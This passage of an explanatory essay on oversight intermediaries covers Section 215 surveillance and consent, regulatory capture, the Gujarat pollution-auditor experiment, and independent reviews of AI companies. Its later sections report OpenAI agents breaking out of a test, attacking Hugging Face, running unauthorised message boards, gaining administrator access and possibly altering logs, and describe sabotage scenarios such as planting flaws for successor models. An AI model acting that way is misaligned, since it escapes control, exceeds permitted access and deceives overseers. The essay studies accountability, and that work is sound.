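The government argued that Congress had approved the programme by extending Section 215 twice without changing it. American courts often presume that when Congress reenacts a law, it knows and accepts how courts and agencies have interpreted that law. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected this argument in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union.

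Judge Gerard Lynch began with the text of the law. The court found that "relevant" could not cover everyone's calls, and extending a law can't change its plain meaning. Lynch also considered whether Congress could have accepted the government's reading.

The government reasonably pointed out that courts don't normally count how many legislators have read an interpretation before presuming that Congress accepts it. Lynch agreed, but explained that this presumption usually makes sense because the interpretation is public and anyone who dislikes it can complain to a representative. If few legislators have heard of it, that is probably because few people object. When an interpretation is secret, nobody outside can object, so the lack of complaints is no evidence that people accept it. Lynch wrote that to say Congress had approved the interpretation "would ignore reality", since only a few members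 had understood the programme and its legal basis well, and the public had known nothing about it.

The court was interpreting a law, but its reasoning also applies to the moral question of what counts as consent. Silence can be a sign of agreement only if people have a chance to find out what is happening and to object.

The controversy after the leak supports the court's view that secrecy, rather than general agreement, explained the earlier lack of controversy. But an informed Congress might still have approved the programme. In July 2013 more than 200 members of the House voted to end it, but they lost. Lynch accepted that Congress could authorize such a programme if it did so clearly. Judge Robert Sack wrote in a separate opinion in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al* that Congress could in effect overrule the decision, because it rested on a statute and not the Constitution.

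### The case for consent through Congress

Defenders of the programme said that elected overseers had consented on the public's behalf. In October 2011 the Justice Department told Wyden and Udall that Congress had reauthorized Section 215 knowing in detail about its classified uses, according to KPCW, a public radio station. Cook made this argument most fully in her dissent. She wrote that some things have to stay secret because publishing them would show adversaries how to avoid detection. The sensible alternative, in her view, is to brief the relevant members of Congress, get a court's approval and supervise the programme closely. She also pointed out that the Constitution lets each house of Congress keep parts of its proceedings secret.

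This argument is stronger than the one the Australian safety committee could make, because the people exposed to the surveillance had elected the people who knew about it. Voters also know that the intelligence committees meet in secret, and could elect candidates who promised to abolish them. In a loose sense, Americans have agreed to let some of their representatives judge secret operations. Wyden accepted this too, and told the Senate that Congress had created the committees because citizens can't inspect an intelligence agency as they can a national forest or a motorway.

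Pitkin's accountability view requires representatives to answer for their decisions, but elections can't make them answer for a decision that voters don't know about. A voter in November 2012 couldn't reward or punish anyone for supporting the telephone programme. The House members who voted in 2011 without access to the briefing paper hadn't knowingly consented to the programme, so they could hardly have consented for their constituents.

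Wyden answered that the government could hide whom it was watching and how, but that citizens needed to know what the law allowed so that they could "ratify or reject" their representatives' decisions. People can consent to let a committee judge secret operations only if they know roughly what kinds of operations it may approve, which they are supposed to learn from the law. If officials can secretly reinterpret the law, people no longer know what they have consented to.

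The distinction isn't always easy to apply. A public statement that Section 215 allowed the government to collect everyone's telephone records would have revealed the programme, even without operational details. Wyden replied that the same reasoning would make every surveillance law secret, since it would have been useful in 1978 to hide the wiretapping rules from the KGB. Later events also weaken the case for secrecy. The court kept renewing the programme after the leak, and officials, who still defended its value, evidently thought it could work when people knew about it.

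### Outside advocates and the 2015 reforms

Section 215 was due to expire again on 1 June 2015, less than a month after the appeals court's ruling. This time Congress debated the programme openly. According to *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, a case page from the privacy group EPIC, the House passed the USA FREEDOM Act in May to end the programme and make the surveillance court more transparent. The bill became law on 2 June and gave the NSA 180 days to stop collecting phone records in bulk.

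In a court filing that July, opponents of bulk collection argued that Congress had known about the appeals court's ruling when it passed the new law and had therefore ratified that ruling, according to the blogger emptywheel (2015). If so, bulk collection should have stopped at once. The court disagreed in October, holding that the new law authorized bulk collection during the transition, as Jurecic (2015) reported in *CA2 Denies Injunctive Relief in ACLU v. Clapper*. The same judges had earlier refused to infer congressional approval from votes taken in secrecy, but they accepted it here because Congress had given it openly.

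The other main reform brought outside lawyers into the surveillance court. Former judges had told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that they were comfortable hearing only from the government about individual suspects, but would have benefited from opposing views when ruling on new programmes. All five board members supported a panel of independent advocates. The appeals court suggested that hearing both sides may partly explain why it disagreed with the surveillance court.

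Under the 2015 act, the surveillance court must appoint an outside adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. The advisers have won at least one important argument. In 2018 they told the court that the FBI wasn't keeping adequate records of its searches for Americans in a database of foreigners' communications. Judge James Boasberg agreed that the FBI's procedures were inadequate, and an appeals court upheld the main part of his ruling the next year.

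The judges still decide when to ask an outside adviser for help. None took part when the FBI applied in 2016 and 2017 to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. An outside adviser who does take part can challenge the government's legal arguments, but can't appeal on their own if the judge rejects the challenge, or tell the public about it while the case remains classified.

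## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays

The surveillance court and the Australian safety committee both relied on information from the governments whose activities they were checking. Such dependence can lead to capture, but capture is hard to prove because an honest intermediary may also agree with the body it checks. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists got around this problem by changing who chose and paid the auditors at about half of a group of polluting factories, and by sending other engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements.

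### What counts as capture

The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, in which he argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state to get subsidies, keep out competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler thought an informed public vote would have rejected the quotas on imported oil, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. But people can't vote on every rule, so they leave such decisions to representatives. If the evidence is secret, even a voter willing to study the question can't find out what a rule costs.

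Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. Later scholars think he exaggerated, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket gives his line about acquired regulation as the main example.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. They would require anyone alleging it to say what the public interest was, specifically enough that the account could be proved wrong, and to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser should also give evidence that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a good part of it.

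Few accusations of capture meet this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, told a railway president that the new federal railway commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Olney was only making a prediction. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board perhaps the best American example, but even there they find the proof of the airlines' role incomplete.

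Of the intermediaries in earlier sections, Titterton comes closest to meeting the standard, because letters record his dealings with British officials. The FDA's acceptance of Northfield's explanation for the heart attacks doesn't meet it, because an official under no influence might also have found that explanation plausible.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it completely. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off with it. Carpenter and Moss suspect weak capture is fairly common, which is a reason to repair a compromised regulator before considering abolishing it.

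### Money, careers and shared outlook

Pressure on an intermediary can also be social rather than financial. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, contrasts material capture, which appeals to self-interest, with cultural capture, which works through identity, status and relationships. Regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, look up to or know socially. In one experiment Kwak describes, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons at random.

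Kwak also describes a visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff of a new consumer protection agency. When a bank executive mistook an employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Such stories suggest that a shared outlook changed a decision, but they can't prove it. Kwak (2016) concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, replying to critics who had asked how anyone could. Regulatory decisions always have several possible causes, and data on regulators' friendships are hard to find.

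The main routes to capture appear below, with examples of the pressure each can create. The two banking examples are Kwak's.

| Route | How it can influence an intermediary | Example of the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A harsh report may cost it a client or its budget | A US regulator of savings banks seemed to attract fee-paying banks by promising lax rules |
| Selection | The body being checked prefers someone sympathetic | Australia sent its candidates' names to London for comment |
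| Dependence on information | It knows mainly what that body tells it | Hospital boards read Northfield's own summary of its trials |
| Hope of future access | Speaking out may mean seeing nothing next time | Wyden would have lost his committee seat for revealing the telephone programme |
| Careers | Its staff may want jobs in the industry | 148 former staff of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists in about 18 months |
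| Shared outlook | It sees the risk as that body does | Titterton had worked on the atomic bomb and sympathized with the British scientists |

Several of these pressures usually act together, so their effects are hard to separate. The Gujarat experiment mainly concerned payment and selection.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat has some of India's most polluted industrial areas and rivers. In 1996 its High Court required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under this scheme, each plant chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. For the plants in the experiment, the audit firm visited in three seasons of the year, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

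The scheme's rules included safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

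Nobody had much faith in the audit results. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2016), manufacturers went to court to end the programme, complaining that the board had never used the reports. The board barely looked at them because it assumed they were wrong. In 2010 the High Court kept the programme and ordered the board to put the data to "meaningful use".

### The experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 in a treatment group and left the other 240, the control group, under the old rules. They made four changes for the treatment group:

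- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

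Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at control plants. Auditors there had no warning, and the results affected neither their pay nor their standing with the board. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with other engineers' measurements at the same plants.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in chimney smoke. They put 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit. The colleges found only 19 percent of plants in that band and 59 percent above the limit. Without the colleges' measurements, the auditors' figures wouldn't have proved fraud, because plants might have been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because it was cheaper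 for an auditor to write down an unremarkable number than to take a measurement.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some remained, since auditors still reported 39 percent of plants under the new system as just below the particulate limit, while the colleges found only 14 percent there.

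Better firms choosing to work under the new system can't explain the difference. Nine audit firms worked for both groups of plants in the first year, and 15 did in the second. On average, the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at treatment plants than at control plants. When the researchers compared these firms' readings with the repeat measurements, the estimated gain in accuracy was also substantial, but chance could explain it.

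This is much better evidence of capture than an official's letter or a job offer. The legal limits provide a definite standard, the repeat measurements show how far the reports departed from it, and the reports became more accurate when plants lost control over their auditors. The experiment can't show what any particular plant asked its auditor to write. Some auditors may have just been saving themselves work, though plants had good reason to hire auditors who did so.

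### What a clean report was worth

Suppose a woman lives beside a control plant whose latest audit reported particulates within the limit. Out of 100 control plants, 59 exceed the limit according to the colleges' measurements, but the auditors report only seven. Even if all seven reports are correct, the other 52 violators must be among the 93 plants with clean reports. So at least 56 percent of the plants with clean reports, like the one beside her, exceed the limit.

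Before she heard about the audit, the neighbour's best guess would have been a 59 percent chance that the plant was violating the limit. The clean report lowers this to 56 percent. The chance would be higher if any of the seven reported violations were mistaken, because more of the violators would then have clean reports.

The same calculation for all pollutants together, using the estimates of Duflo and colleagues, shows how much the new system improved matters.

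| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Readings the auditors reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Minimum share of those that were really above it | 34% | 8% |

A clean reading under the old system lowered the estimated chance of a violation from 44 percent to 34 percent at best. Under the new system it could be more useful, lowering the estimate from about 39 percent to 8 percent (38.5 minus 33.1, divided by 66.9).

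The 8 percent is probably too low. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor will sometimes record a violation at a plant that passes the repeat test, and sometimes pass a plant that fails it. In this calculation, the first kind of mismatch offsets some of the second. Still, the auditors' total was now close to the colleges'.

Random assignment made the auditors more trustworthy than when the plant chose them, but it gave the neighbour no more say than before. She did not choose the auditor, who still reported to the plant and the board and did not represent her.

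### Which plants cut their pollution

From April to July 2011, about six months after the last audit visits, the researchers surveyed pollution at 408 of the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, a moderate difference compared with the usual variation between plants. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, where pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

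A few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of the result. Capping the highest readings reduced the overall difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because an honest report was most likely to get them punished. When the board's own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10 percent of cases led to a closure warning or the loss of water or electricity, compared with more than 70 percent when pollution was above ten times the limit. An honest audit of a plant at twice the limit could therefore make little difference to the air its neighbors breathe.

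Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs of the reform at $1,300 per plant, including pollution equipment, and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. They stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Would changing the payer be enough?

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a firm known for leniency would still win business. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody repeated their measurements, a plant could bribe its auditor with little risk. Higher pay alone might do nothing, since an auditor could keep the money and go on inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of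 an audit was reasonably high.

Paying auditors for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the new pay began. Nothing similar happened at control plants. The researchers hadn't randomized the timing, so something else could have caused the jump, but accurate reporting seems the most likely explanation.

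New Mexico's EEG shows that evaluators paid by the body they review don't always write favourable reports, at least when that body doesn't choose them. An AI evaluator that takes no fee still faces other pressure if the company selects it and can end its access.

Auditors might be expected to favour the companies that hire them, and regulators, auditors and plants in Gujarat had all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable. But people could not have known how quickly the same audit firms would improve under different rules. Some accounting scholars had argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat results count against the most pessimistic version of that view, although an auditor who spends about three days a year at a factory is less involved than an accountant who spends months with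 a company's books.

The reform also relied on pollution being easy to measure again. An engineer can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's. The EEG could repeat radiation measurements around the New Mexico repository, but nobody could check a prediction about the next 10,000 years by taking another measurement.

Even in Gujarat, the repeat measurements were better at testing whether auditors' readings were correct than whether the audits gave a complete picture of pollution. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls or run its boiler more gently that day. Each year, roughly a quarter to a third of plants submitted no audit. Duflo and colleagues found signs that these included especially dirty plants in the control group.

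The auditors' reports also went to a regulator that could punish polluters. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants that went on to submit audits. Without that threat, plants would have had little reason to respond to more accurate reports. The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that plants' auditors might eventually have colluded with the colleges checking them.

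### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because companies that issue debt often pay for their own ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team rated complex debt securities more accurately than the team responsible for the ratings business. The size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. Both studies suggest that the conflict of interest affects ratings, but they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because neither randomly changed who paid.

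Reputation can also push auditors to report accurately, because an auditor whose approval nobody trusts has little to sell. This matters more when a few well-known audit firms dominate a market. There was some sign of it even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. However, a handful of agencies dominated credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that concentration alone doesn't keep reports reliable.

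Random assignment would also have a bigger drawback for company accounts than for chimneys. A financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so a new auditor every year might miss things that one familiar with the company would catch. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. American lawmakers chose a milder reform in 2002. They created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies but did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had recommended such a requirement.

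### From Gujarat to national rules

The pollution board's leadership approved a permanent version of the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. The revised scheme included random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and repeat checks by academic auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment. Adoption shows that the regulator found the results convincing, but not whether auditors stayed honest after the researchers left.

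More government inspections would be a poor substitute for better audits. According to a summary of their grant report on Grantome, the researchers found in a companion study that extra inspections were a costly way to reduce pollution, because the board had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up.

India's environment ministry issued national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. The rules provide for auditors to be assigned at random and forbid them to take on projects to which they have personal, financial or professional links, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and limited transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility and public participation. Policy Circle's *Environment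 Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a central or pooled fund for the fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

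## METR's investigation at OpenAI

A court ordered Gujarat's factories to submit audits, whereas OpenAI decided for itself whether to admit outside investigators and on what terms. In July 2026 the company's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote its own account of the incident and asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate part of it.

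### The terms of the investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Following METR's usual policy, they took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. The credits probably gave them less reason to favour OpenAI than a fee would have, but made the pace of the work depend on the company.

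OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. Six of the questions resembled items on a list METR had earlier published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

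Three other topics on METR's list were out of scope: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent another attack.

METR's investigators could ask OpenAI for data but couldn't retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved, an internal research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer could either.

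The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

### How the evidence grew

The main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had sent each other. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. If the investigation had ended after that visit, it would have been based on a small part of this material.

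| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the agents' messages | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Clearer, but most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Based on a bit over 90 percent of the relevant activity |

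The full set of messages arrived late on the last day of the first visit. On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader data collection, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the broader collection would take substantially longer to assemble.

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the attack, a method likely to miss anything the company didn't already know about. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched harder and traced six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages. It estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30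 percent of the relevant activity.

This was an unusually good way to check whether the collection of transcripts was complete. Every message had an author, so if a message's author wasn't in the collection, a transcript was probably missing.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The transcripts were chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message store. The investigators redid all their graphs and most of their analysis. They also learned that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was usually the name of an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work.

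New Mexico's evaluators got a borehole deepened because the state had sued. The METR team had no such leverage. If OpenAI had declined to assemble the larger set, the team could only have reported that it was missing.

The cut-off date also weakened the evidence from within the permitted period. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the messages, so they might have altered or deleted some before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and they had no transcripts from those days.

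### Using an AI model to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that models process), so three people could not have read them in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked samples by hand, but both the transcripts and Sol's reports were hard to follow.

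Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. It left a lot of data out of one draft graph and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. When the investigators had Sol review the case again, it suggested that the first analysis might have made the act sound too worrying.

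Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no specific sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their explanation of the agents' motives, which depended more on Sol's summaries.

After METR's investigators left OpenAI's offices, they couldn't go back to the transcripts to check anything they were unsure about. For one episode added later, they could only report that Sol's analysis didn't make clear whether the agent had carried out its plan. They wrote, convincingly, that an investigation of this size would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available, but OpenAI had decided how much time that was.

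### What a redaction summary statement can tell a reader

In a *redaction summary statement* on the first page of their report, the investigators say that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing "important to our conclusions".

Notes in the text describe several redactions. The private version contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 of them in the public version. The investigators therefore paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model.

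Such a statement helps readers tell a clean report from a trimmed one. People who read the full version are vouching that the cuts did not hide anything their conclusions depended on. Their assurance has some value because the statement is also meant to warn readers if the investigators believe important material is missing and couldn't agree with the company on how to describe it.

However, readers can't check the assurance, and it covers only what mattered to the investigators' own conclusions. Someone who wants to know whether OpenAI's next model might do the same thing could care a great deal about how the company trained this one. The assurance also can't cover evidence the investigators never saw.

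Where the company allows it, describing each cut is more useful because readers can then form an opinion about whether the omission matters. For example, in a review of OpenAI's safety testing of its gpt-oss models, METR (2025) disclosed that it had removed a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

### Dependence on future invitations

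In a footnote, the investigators said that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

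Both statements can be true, because an investigator can report every finding accurately and still soften the wording, move an awkward detail to a footnote or accept a doubtful redaction. But the statement about the redactions depends on the investigators' judgment of whether the missing material was important, and they made that judgment during the process that they say the concern affected.

The admission is to their credit, and few of the intermediaries in the earlier cases volunteered anything like it. Readers can infer from it that any bias probably favoured OpenAI, but not how large it was. In Gujarat, other engineers could repeat the auditors' measurements and compare the results. Here, comparing the published report with the private drafts would show some of what changed, but the public doesn't have the drafts.

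Hope of future access is one way investigators can be captured by the companies they investigate, though in this case the motive wasn't only self-interest. If companies stopped inviting investigators, the public would learn less about the next incident, so a slightly gentler report now might serve the people exposed to the risk better in the long run. But the investigators made that choice on the public's behalf without being asked.

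METR also depends on companies in its other work. The developers that took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated, so it will need the developers' agreement again.

It also depends on helpful employees, and by 1 October OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI said that he and two colleagues had broken its rules on sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR. The firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the company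 said in a statement (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

OpenAI hasn't published details that would settle the matter. The three feared that it would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or narrow auditors' access. OpenAI still chose METR as one of its assessors in November, but employees who heard Korbak's account may be more guarded with the next investigators.

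### Objections to the terms, and the case for them

Critics argued that hardly any other industry would call such an investigation independent, because OpenAI had set its limits and could choose not to invite anyone next time. They also thought it had left out the most serious events. OpenAI's agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May, and after 13 July they broke into more of the company's own systems.

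OpenAI stopped at 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. That cutoff makes sense for an account of the attack, but less so for people who want to know whether OpenAI can control its agents, because a break-in at OpenAI itself bears more directly on that question. OpenAI's report covered the wider period, but the METR team didn't see it before publication and had no mandate to confirm it, so the public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of those events.

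However, OpenAI brought the investigators in during its own inquiry, and twice invited them back to address gaps they had found. The investigators also told the public things the company would not have. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's 37-page report included none of the agents' actual messages. The investigators published 91 pages with many direct quotations, and corrected a common misunderstanding in the press about why the agents had attacked.

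METR called the investigation an "excellent precedent". But METR wanted to be invited back, which gave it a reason to be generous, so the published findings are better evidence of the investigation's value than this praise. The findings suggest that restricted access was worth having, though they don't show that the restrictions were necessary. The later visits produced a much better report, which suggests that the original two days were far too few.

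### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, under one of these principles, OpenAI should have time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

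| Assessor | What it will examine | How it will work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
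| Transluce | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI must approve |

Some of the terms give readers more protection than the August ones did. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work publicly essential. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

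According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the assessor will publish which access requests OpenAI declined and give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. People with some authority over the company will therefore see the full evidence, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure and the public had no part in choosing it.

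People disagree about whether any of this amounts to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to abandon it quietly.

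OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but he concluded that they did not meet the pledge.

The critics are right about the first phase. Transluce, which had good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a broader assessment in early 2027, which could bring that access closer to an employee's. For now, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One such model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the July attack, so the same rule would have blocked most of the August report.

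## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

OpenAI brought METR in to investigate a single incident. Anthropic had been using METR as a regular reviewer since 2025, so we can trace how the access, terms and verdicts changed over a year.

METR reviews what Anthropic now calls risk reports, in which the company estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and explains why. Anthropic keeps some of the evidence out of the public versions. METR usually sees more than the public does, and then publishes its opinion of the argument.

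| Review | What METR saw | What Anthropic kept private or could cut | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on sabotage | The full report, internal documents and staff interviews | Technical passages, and answers to METR's checklist | Risk low |
| March 2026, on sabotage | The full report and other private material | Some passages of the report | Risk very low but not negligible, though several claims were weak |
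| May 2026, on automated research | The report and some private material | Much of the underlying evidence | Risk very low, but the report didn't establish it |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal report only | It could cut or veto the review, and did neither | Risk probably low, on inadequate evidence |
| November 2026, on automated research | The internal report, company data and interviews | It could cut any non-public information | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

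### The first three reviews

In its summer 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to commit *sabotage*, meaning that a model acts on its own, for aims its developer didn't intend, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For instance, a model might plant hidden flaws in code for a future model to exploit, or tamper with its successor's training data. Anthropic thought Opus 4 was too unreliable at long, complex tasks to do much of this, couldn't dependably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and probably had no lasting dangerous goals.

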